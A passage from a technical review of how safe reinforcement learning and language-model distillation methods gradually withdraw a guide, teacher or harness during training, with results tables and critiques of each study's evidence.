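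The last row is effectively training without a guide. At a radius of 0.56, Ant hits the ground before it leaves the region, so the recovery policy almost never acts. PPO fell 33,984 times in the same set of experiments, and the difference between the two counts is within the noise. The linear schedule withdraws the guide almost completely about four-fifths of the way through training, so its low total includes a final stretch in which the learner acted almost alone.

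At the opposite extreme, with a small region whose radius stayed fixed at 0.1, Ant fell only four times in 8 million steps but earned a reward of 990. The robot receives a bonus of 1 for every step it stays up, and an episode has 1,000 steps, so it had probably learned to do little more than stand.

On Go1, however, a region fixed at half the maximum radius led to fewer than half as many falls as the linear schedule for growing the region (390 ± 43 against 830), with nearly the same reward (5,409 against 5,509). Daneshmand and colleagues conclude that the schedule is useful on this robot mainly because it avoids a search for a good fixed radius. With a fixed radius, though, the learner still depends on its guide in any state outside the region.

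There is less evidence on how fast the region should grow. On HalfCheetah, raising the maximum radius from 2.0 to 3.2 meant that the recovery policy stopped having any effect after about half of training instead of four-fifths, and falls rose from 15–33 to 164 ± 211. On Ant, however, spreading the same growth over twice as many steps led to 4,227 ± 2,958 falls, four times as many as in the shorter run. A slower handover also means more steps in which to fall, so it doesn't necessarily lower the total.

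### When the recovery policy can't catch the robot

A fourth robot, the two-legged Walker2D, falls quickly and is hard to save. Daneshmand and colleagues first used a distance similar to the one for the other robots, and it worked badly. In 61% of the falls, the recovery policy had never acted during the episode, because the body could collapse to the ground without leaving the region.

They then rescaled the distance so that it reaches about 1 at the point where the robot falls, whether by sinking or tipping over. With a maximum radius of 0.2, the robot fell 9,634 times, compared with 37,954 for PPO. Larger radii gave less protection, with 17,722 falls at 0.4 and 29,984 at 0.8. Even at 0.2, the final reward was 25% lower than PPO's, and switching off the recovery policy reduced it by more than half.

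The recovery policy's skill mattered even more. To measure it, the researchers collected states from which an unassisted robot would almost certainly fall, and counted how many of them each recovery policy could save:

| Recovery policy | Training falls | Final reward |
|---|---|---|
| None (PPO) | 37,954 ± 5,182 | 848 ± 192 |
| Saves 97% | 9,634 ± 2,647 | 636 ± 117 |
| Saves 72% | 120,080 ± 12,731 | 29 ± 20 |
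| Saves 58% | 115,608 ± 62,204 | 30 ± 17 |

A recovery policy that rescued the learner from nearly three-quarters of the states in which it would otherwise have failed still made training three times as dangerous as using no guide. When the region in which the learner keeps control is this small, the recovery policy takes over at every minor wobble, including many that the learner could have survived, and then fails in some of them. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend measuring how often the recovery policy succeeds before the learner starts training, because the reward it earned in its own training did not predict this rate.

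### A teacher that learns when to change its rules

In SafeExplorer the region grows on a schedule, even if the learner is still falling. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Curriculum Induction* (Turchetta, Kolobov and colleagues, 2020) instead uses measured safety to decide when the learner gets more freedom. Its teacher has a small library of interventions, each with a set of trigger states and a rule for moving the learner from those states to a safe one. The teacher doesn't need to be able to do the task, just as someone can catch a child falling off a bicycle without knowing how to ride one.

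The teacher uses one intervention at a time. It moves on to the next when the learner's average return is above one threshold and the learner's rate of triggering the intervention is below another. Unlike the standard jump-start gate, this rule holds back a learner that often succeeds but also often gets into danger.

The teacher chooses the order of the interventions and the thresholds by trial and error across many learners. It trains one learner from start to finish, adjusts its rules based on the final result, and tries them on a new learner. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings in few attempts.

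Turchetta and colleagues prove that training is completely safe if the trigger states include all unsafe states and no single action can lead from outside the trigger states to an unsafe one. Under these conditions, the teacher always intervenes before the learner reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee holds for any order of interventions, so the schedule affects only the learner's final performance. The guarantee also assumes that interventions always work, but Walker2D's weaker recovery policies did not always work.

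One test used Frozen Lake, a grid where the learner must reach a goal without falling into the water. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and sideways otherwise. Two gentle interventions put the learner back where it was one step earlier, and a strict one sends it back to the start. Learners trained with only the strict intervention never explored far enough to reach the goal. Those trained with only a gentle one reached it but then stopped improving, because they relied on being able to undo mistakes. After 30 learners, the teacher had settled on using a gentle intervention first and the strict one later, which gave the best results. Without a teacher, learners also found sensible policies, but slowly and with thousands of failures.

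The other test was Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that must land on a pad without sensing how far away the ground is. Both interventions catch the craft when it leaves a funnel-shaped corridor above the pad, and the corridor is either narrow or wide. The teacher learned to start with the narrow one and then switch to the wide one. Ten learners trained under each condition and then flew without any help:

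| Intervention | Failures during training | Successful landings afterwards | Failures afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,228.8 | 90.1% | 7.9% |
| Narrow throughout | 1.0 | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| Wide throughout | 3.4 | 81.4% | 17.6% |
| Narrow, then wide | 1.6 | 88.4% | 10.5% |

The narrow corridor produced the fewest failures during training but the most afterwards. Switching to the wide corridor removed most of this disadvantage and added almost no training failures. The resulting learners were nearly as good as those trained without help, and they failed 1.6 times during training instead of 1,228.8.

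The teacher's rules also worked for learners it had not seen. Learners with noisy sensors failed 2.95 times during training, compared with 1,651.9 times without a teacher. Learners with a smaller network failed 2.2 times, compared with 1,368.1 without a teacher.

These results show that changing the intervention beats keeping the same one, but they are weaker evidence about when to change it. On Frozen Lake, Turchetta and colleagues also tried an existing method that works out an order separately for each learner, which slowed training because it had to try out the interventions each time. They did not test a timetable that switches from the narrow corridor to the wide one after a fixed number of steps. If such a timetable did equally well, the order would explain the gain and the gate would be unnecessary. Searching for good rules also requires training separate learners, which is easy to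 do in a simulator. On real machines, the search would make sense only if many later learners could use the result.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

A hand-drawn region or a library of interventions requires someone to know in advance where the danger is. SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026), lets the learner estimate this from its own experience. It starts with a prior policy that is cautious but not very good at the task, such as one trained on recorded data or in a simulator. It also learns a probabilistic model of the environment, which predicts a range of possible outcomes for each action.

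SOOPER uses its model's range of predictions optimistically for reward and pessimistically for safety. It chooses actions that might earn high reward, but returns control to the prior policy when the cost might exceed the limit. If the limit is 8 and the model predicts a cost of 3, give or take 6, the cost could reach 9, so the prior policy acts. After more experience, the prediction might be 3, give or take 2, and the learner could continue.

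In this example, the guide withdraws without a preset schedule, because the same state stops triggering it once the model becomes more certain. SOOPER's planning may have a similar effect. The learner trains in a simulation built from the model, and each simulated episode ends when the prior policy takes over. If continuing would earn more reward, the learner has an incentive to find routes that never require the prior policy.

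Wendl and colleagues prove that SOOPER satisfies its safety constraint, a limit on cost, throughout learning. They also bound its total regret and conclude that it converges to an optimal policy. The safety result is only as reliable as the prior policy and the model's uncertainty estimates. If the model is wrong about a cliff edge but its estimated uncertainty there is low, the prior policy may take over too late.

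Convergence to an optimal policy also implies that handovers to the guide, SOOPER's prior policy, become rare where they lower reward. Otherwise, the average loss would never approach zero. The speed of this decline should depend on how quickly experience makes the model more certain. Where the prior is already as good as any safe alternative, SOOPER could keep using it indefinitely without adding to its regret.

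Wendl and colleagues report that SOOPER outperformed leading methods on standard safe-learning benchmarks, and that tests on real hardware agreed with the theory. The hardware tests are an advantage over SafeExplorer and curriculum induction, whose evidence comes only from simulation. Checking whether the guide withdraws by itself would require plotting the prior policy's share of steps during training, then testing the final learner with the prior switched off.

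## Withdrawing a teacher during language-model training

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. The state is the prompt plus all the text so far, including any results from tools, and the action is the next token or, for an agent, the next tool call. Every token becomes part of the next state, so an early mistake can compound. For example, if a button is 1,184 pixels from the left of the screen and the model starts writing its position with a 7, no later digits can make the answer correct.

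The guide is usually another language model, called the teacher, and it can help in two ways. It can write part of the text, which changes the states the learner encounters. Or the learner can write all the text while the teacher scores or corrects each token, and the weight of this signal in the training loss falls over time. Only the first method resembles lowering β or shortening the guide horizon h, so experiments on loss weights are at best indirect evidence about handing over control.

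### Scheduled sampling

An early method used no teacher model. A network that predicts text is normally trained with the true previous token as its input, but when it generates text on its own, its input is the last token it produced. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed choosing randomly between these two inputs at every position during training. With some probability, which plays the role of β, the input is the true previous token, and otherwise it is a token the model produced.

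They lowered this probability linearly, exponentially or along an inverse sigmoid. The inverse sigmoid schedule sets it to $k/(k+e^{i/k})$ after i updates, where k is a constant. With k = 1,000, the probability stays close to 1 at first, reaches one half after about 6,900 updates and is below 0.05 by update 10,000.

Ferenc Huszár objected in the same year that the objective is inconsistent, meaning that even unlimited data and perfect optimisation need not produce the right model. Suppose half of the training texts read "New York" and half "Los Angeles". When the model's own first word replaces the true one, the target for the second word still comes from the recording. The model can therefore receive "New" as its input and "Angeles" as its target. If it picks first words in the right proportions, it will learn to follow "New" with "York" with probability

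$$\beta + \frac{1-\beta}{2}$$

The probability of "York" after "New" is 75% at β = 0.5 and 50% at β = 0, where the model writes "New Angeles" as often as "New York". Lowering β makes the targets worse here, whereas in DAgger's theorem it reduces the penalty. The results differ because DAgger's expert labels the state the learner reached, and so would label "New" with "York".

A teacher model can supply such labels for text. In *on-policy distillation*, the learner writes the text and the teacher gives its probabilities for the next token at every position. This answers Huszár's objection as long as the teacher's predictions remain sensible after the learner's mistakes. Li, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *CA-OPD*, warn that the predictions may not remain sensible, especially early in training, when the learner makes the most mistakes.

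### Starting from part of a correct solution

Other methods apply the guide horizon to text. Xi and colleagues introduced reverse-curriculum training for reasoning in 2024. The learner first completes a correct solution that lacks only its last steps, and the starting point then moves back towards the question.

Text suits this method because returning to a saved state only requires pasting in the opening of the solution. For an agent with tools, training may also have to repeat the recorded tool calls to restore the files or web pages. As in jump-starting, the learner does not practice continuing from its own opening steps until h reaches zero.

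According to *Guide, Then Let Go*, existing methods that put expert text into the learner's attempts either keep it throughout training or withdraw it on a hand-set schedule. *Where to Start, How to Move* is an exception because its rule moves the starting point forward or backward depending on the learner's success.

Related methods control how much of a long episode the distillation uses. Tan, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *ATOD*, compared one of them, a curriculum called TCOD, with distillation over whole episodes. They trained learners of three sizes on household tasks, web shopping and questions that require a search engine. TCOD's average success rate was 1.1 points higher for one size and about one point lower for the other two, so it gave no consistent advantage.

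### A teacher that replaces improbable tokens

In confidence-aware on-policy distillation (CA-OPD), the teacher and learner share control of the text. The learner proposes a token, and if the teacher assigns it a probability below a threshold, the teacher's most likely token replaces it. The learner then continues from the corrected text. The loss trains the learner to produce the replacement token where there is one, and to match the teacher's probabilities where the learner keeps its own token.

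The floor stays at 0.50 for the first tenth of training, then falls along a cosine curve to 0.25. At most two tokens can have a probability of 0.50 or more, so at first the learner nearly always has to choose the teacher's most probable token. At 0.25, up to four tokens can pass. The rule resembles SafeExplorer's growing safe region, except that it checks the proposed action as well as the state. It also never removes the teacher completely, although the teacher intervenes less often as the learner improves.

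Li and colleagues trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model to find the place on a screen that an instruction refers to and to read text in images. They used a separate 9-billion-parameter teacher for each skill. The table shows the learner's scores without a teacher after training, on one benchmark per skill.

| How the training text arises | Tokens from the teacher | Finding screen targets | Reading English text |
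|---|---|---|---|
| Learner writes everything | 0% | 40.8 | 50.8 |
| Teacher writes everything | 100% | 44.2 | 51.6 |
| Teacher tokens at random positions | 3.9% | 40.2 | 50.6 |
| Corrections in the loss but not in the text | 0% | 40.9 | 51.4 |
| Replacements, fixed floor of 0.25 | 4.9% | 44.6 | 52.4 |
| Replacements, schedule reversed | 4.9% | 44.4 | 51.7 |
| Replacements, falling floor | 5.4% | 45.9 | 52.5 |

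The third row, where teacher tokens were placed at random, is close to DAgger's mixture with β = 0.04, and it did no better than β = 0. Placing a similar number of teacher tokens where the learner's proposals were improbable gained about five points on screen targets. SaGui compared a timetable with a switch but had no control that gave the same amount of help at random moments. The comparison with random placement here favours the switch, but only for accuracy, not safety.

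The fourth row shows that the teacher's correction has to replace the learner's mistake in the text the learner continues from. When the learner trained on the same kind of correction but continued from its own mistake, almost all of the gain on screen targets disappeared. In a separate test, the learner finished the same answer twice, once from its own rejected token and once from the teacher's replacement. The replacement improved the result in 58 of 95 screen-target cases, so one token often affected the rest of the answer.

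On all six benchmarks for the two skills, training on text written entirely by the teacher worked better than training on text written entirely by the learner. On three of the four reading benchmarks, the learner trained only on its own text ended with a lower score than it had at the start of this training. Its mistakes seem to have spoiled much of that text.

The schedule contributed less than the placement of the corrections. The falling floor beat the fixed one on five of the six benchmarks, but its average gain over all six was only 0.4 points. With scores averaged over three training runs, a difference that small could be chance. The reversed schedule is a more useful comparison because it covers the same range of floors in the opposite order. It scored 1.6 points lower on screen targets and 0.8 lower on English text, which suggests that strictness helps more at the start of training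 than at the end.

Li and colleagues conclude that the frequency of intervention alone does not explain their results, though it does seem to explain part of them. An earlier method, speculative knowledge distillation, replaces tokens that rank too low among the teacher's choices. When Li and colleagues raised its replacement rate from 0.16% to 3.41%, its score on screen targets rose from 41.2 to 44.0, closing more than half of its gap with CA-OPD.

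### When a teacher's signal stops helping

In the next three methods, the learner writes all of the text. These methods combine a teacher's signal with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm in which the learner makes a group of attempts at each task and the attempts that earn more than the group's average reward are reinforced. If every attempt fails, all the rewards equal the average, and the learner gets no signal from GRPO. It still learns from the teacher's signal, which covers every token whether or not the attempt succeeds.

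*Guide, Then Let Go* tested when this help stops being useful. It trained eight versions of a learner, from weak to strong, for 15 more updates each on household tasks, with and without the signal from the same teacher. The signal raised the learner's success rate by 14 percentage points when the teacher was 41 points ahead, but lowered it by 3 points when the two were almost equal in skill and by 21 points when the learner was 10 points ahead.

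The researchers therefore designed gap-adaptive teacher scheduling (GATS), which sets the weight of the teacher's signal to

$$w = \max\left(1 - \frac{M_{\text{learner}}}{M_{\text{teacher}}},\; 0\right)$$

$M_{\text{learner}}$ is the learner's average success rate over its last five updates, and $M_{\text{teacher}}$ is the teacher's average at the end of its own training. If the teacher's average is 60%, the weight is 0.75 when the learner's is 15% and 0.25 when it is 45%. Once the learner reaches 60%, the signal stops permanently. This schedule is performance-gated but doesn't have the jumps of a staged guide horizon.

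The researchers compared GATS with timetables in three simulated environments: household tasks, web shopping and school science experiments. The learner had 7 billion parameters. The teacher had 1.5 billion but had already trained on the tasks. Training lasted 150 updates. The table shows success rates in per cent.

| Weight of the teacher's signal | Household | Shopping | Science | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
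| GATS | 84.4 | 76.3 | 48.4 | 69.7 |
| Linear, zero at update 20 | 83.9 | 74.0 | 47.1 | 68.3 |
| Linear, zero at update 40 | 74.0 | 75.0 | 29.7 | 59.6 |
| Linear, zero at update 60 | 76.3 | 68.5 | 45.1 | 63.3 |
| Linear, zero at update 80 | 77.9 | 68.8 | 44.0 | 63.5 |
| Cosine, zero at update 80 | 71.4 | 71.1 | 44.0 | 62.2 |
| Constant for 80 updates, then zero | 69.8 | 65.1 | 36.7 | 57.2 |
| Linear, ending when GATS ended | 82.6 | 65.9 | 43.2 | 63.9 |

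GATS beat the linear, cosine and abrupt schedules of 80 updates by 6.16, 7.55 and 12.50 percentage points on average. However, the linear schedule did better with 20 updates, coming within 1.4 points of GATS, a gap that could be due to the limited number of test episodes. The best length for the linear schedule was 20 updates for the household and science tasks and 40 for shopping.

The last row is meant to separate the effect of adapting the weight from the effect of when the teacher is withdrawn. Its linear schedule reached zero when GATS had withdrawn the teacher, after 52 updates on household tasks and 29 on the other two, yet it averaged almost 6 points less than GATS. This would be strong evidence for adapting the weight if the scores were more stable, but they vary too erratically for the schedule's length to be a sensible explanation. On shopping, the linear schedule scored 74.0 with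 20 updates, 65.9 with 29 and 75.0 with 40. On science, it scored 47.1 with 20 updates, 29.7 with 40 and 45.1 with 60.

Each score averages three evaluations of a single trained model, so it doesn't show how much the result would vary if training were repeated. The dips suggest variation of ten points or more, which is enough to account for most of the differences in the table. The safest claim for GATS is that it scored highest without a search for the right length.

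### Ending the signal early or keeping a little of it

In *Teacher-Guided Policy Optimization for On-Policy Reasoning Distillation under Large Policy Divergence*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) studied withdrawal in mathematical reasoning. Their method, TGPO, uses a loss that raises the probability of the teacher's most likely token at each point in the learner's text. The weight of this loss starts at 0.002 and falls linearly to zero at step 200 of 300, so the last third of training uses only rewards.

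Liu and colleagues compared this schedule with three others. A constant weight of 0.002 did well at first but levelled off early. A decay that reached zero only at step 300 ended with a lower reward. A schedule that started ten times as strong and also ended at step 200 held down rewards early in training. They conclude that training needs a final phase without the teacher.

A simpler possible explanation is that less total guidance was better. The total weight over all steps was 1.5 times that of the best schedule for the decay to step 300, three times for the constant weight, and ten times for the strong start. A run with a constant weight of about 0.0007 would match the best schedule's total and test whether the final phase matters. The comparison also uses rewards during training, not test scores.

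Test scores are available for the constant weight and the best schedule:

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 43.4 | 52.1 |
| Constant teacher weight | 44.1 | 56.0 |
| Weight falling to zero at step 200 | 45.6 | 56.8 |

In mathematics, withdrawing the teacher's signal contributed more of the gain than the signal itself, but in other subjects most of the gain came from having a teacher.

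The type of teacher signal can matter more than its schedule. Liu and colleagues also tried a common form of distillation that penalises tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, without indicating a better token. When a small learner was trained this way with a teacher from a different model family, its answers grew to the limit of about 8,000 tokens within 55 steps, and training collapsed. With TGPO, answers stayed at a normal length. GATS uses the penalising form, but its teachers and learners all come from one model family.

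ATOD also uses the penalising form with models from one family, but it never removes the teacher. Over the first 80 of 150 steps, the weight of the teacher's signal falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1, where it stays, while the weight of the reward rises from 1.0 to 2.0. Tan and colleagues keep the teacher's signal at this low weight to prevent the learner from drifting too far. Their method also gives more weight to turns where the learner and teacher disagree or the learner is uncertain.

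When Tan and colleagues kept both weights constant, the average success rate fell from 83.9% to 74.1% over two tasks and three sizes of learner. Nearly two-thirds of this drop came from the smallest learner on web shopping, whose success rate fell from 86.7% to 49.2%. The other five results fell by about 4 points on average. Because the comparison fixed both weights at once, it doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from lowering the teacher's weight and how much from raising the reward's.

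In another test, on household tasks, a learner trained with the teacher alone for 80 steps and then with rewards alone, and its performance stayed below ATOD's. This agrees with the poor score of the abrupt schedule in *Guide, Then Let Go*, but the abrupt switch may not be the only cause, because the learner also got no reward for the first 80 steps.

Whether it is wise to keep a weak signal probably depends on the teacher. In Tan and colleagues' own tests, the teachers were several times larger than the learners, and ATOD's learners still ended above them on household tasks and web shopping. *Guide, Then Let Go* reports results for ATOD with teachers smaller than the learners, averaged over all test sets:

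| Teacher and learner (billions of parameters) | Rewards only | ATOD | GATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 7 | 53.0 | 49.7 | 64.8 |
| 1.5 and 14 | 61.9 | 47.7 | 66.3 |
| 3 and 7 | 53.0 | 61.2 | 64.7 |

ATOD did 14 points worse than training without any teacher when the weakest teacher was paired with the strongest learner, but it helped with the better teacher. The permanent signal is a likely reason for the loss, since a teacher did harm in the eight-learner experiment once the learner had overtaken it. ATOD's fixed timetable may also have kept the signal strong for too long, and these tests don't separate the two explanations.

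### Withdrawing the program around an agent

An agent's guide can also be ordinary software. A *harness* is the program around a language model that runs its tools, keeps track of its progress and checks its answers. Yang, Chai and Wen (2026), in *Harness Annealing*, tried to train models to manage without most of it. Their agents answered questions about large code repositories, with four layers of support:

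- Tools for searching and reading files, with safeguards and a limit on tokens.
- State support, which records recent steps and progress and detects repeated actions.
- A workflow, which leads the agent through finding, reading and connecting evidence before it answers.
- Verification, which checks a draft answer and can send the agent back for more evidence.

Training began with recordings of a stronger model, GPT-5.5, working with all four layers. The next three stages introduced recordings made without verification, then without the workflow as well, and finally with tools alone. Each stage was one pass through a fixed set of examples, so the schedule was fixed in advance. The later stages also included some recordings with more support, to preserve what the model had already learned.

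The learner never acted during training. All the states came from GPT-5.5's episodes, so the method is a form of behavioural cloning in which the recordings change. It therefore gives no evidence about the states a learner reaches once it has control, but it tests whether a model can take over decisions that software used to make.

Yang and colleagues tested every version with each amount of support. These are the scores with tools alone on two sets of questions, SWE-QA and SWE-QA-Pro, as judged by GPT-5.5 on a scale of 5 to 100:

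| Training | 9B model, SWE-QA | 9B model, Pro | 35B model, SWE-QA | 35B model, Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.9 | 58.0 | 78.1 | 72.2 |
| Recordings with full support | 72.0 | 74.6 | 80.6 | 81.8 |
| Then without verification | 77.4 | 77.1 | 80.3 | 79.9 |
| Then without the workflow | 77.0 | 77.7 | 81.0 | 83.2 |
| Then with tools alone | 76.3 | 77.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 |
| Tools-alone recordings from the start | 72.5 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 81.0 |

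After the stage without the workflow, both models did about as well with tools alone as they had with full support before the withdrawal began. The last stage of the schedule lowered all four scores slightly.

The bottom row is the closest to a control, because those models trained only on tools-only recordings. They came within half a point of the final stage of gradual withdrawal in three of the four columns. The exception is the smaller model on SWE-QA, where gradual withdrawal led by almost 4 points. Even that lead may come from extra training, since the gradual versions went through four stages instead of one. Yang and colleagues used a single random seed and acknowledge that they cannot attribute the gains to the order of the stages.

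They also separately tested the smaller model's decision whether to stop and answer or continue searching. They gave it fixed points from earlier episodes, including the reasoning before the decision, and removed the harness's instructions. Its score for choosing correctly rose from 64 to 88 over the three stages of withdrawal. With the instructions, the score fell slightly, from 96 to 94. The model came to depend less on the instructions, but reasoning it had not written helped it decide.

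### Unsafe actions

CA-OPD, GATS, TGPO, ATOD and *Harness Annealing* report accuracies, rewards, success rates and judges' scores, but none counts unsafe actions. Most of the tasks leave little room for harm. The mathematics learner only writes text, the shop is simulated, and the agents in *Harness Annealing* can read a code repository but not change it. Yang and colleagues also keep the tool safeguards on at every stage and withdraw only help with the task.

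Some of these environments could still provide such a count. In the shopping task, an agent fails if it buys the wrong product or runs out of turns. Outside a simulator, a wrong purchase costs money, but running out of turns usually doesn't. Logging wrong purchases at each stage of training would show whether agents make more of them as the teacher's weight falls.

The two kinds of withdrawal would also carry different risks. In GATS, TGPO and ATOD, the teacher never blocks an action, so lowering its weight removes no protection during training, although it may change what the learner does later. A rule like CA-OPD's could stop a dangerous tool call before the agent carried it out, and relaxing the floor would weaken that protection. The protection would be unreliable even with the floor in place, because the rule blocks actions that are improbable under the teacher, and would allow a command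 to delete a folder if the teacher gave it a high probability.
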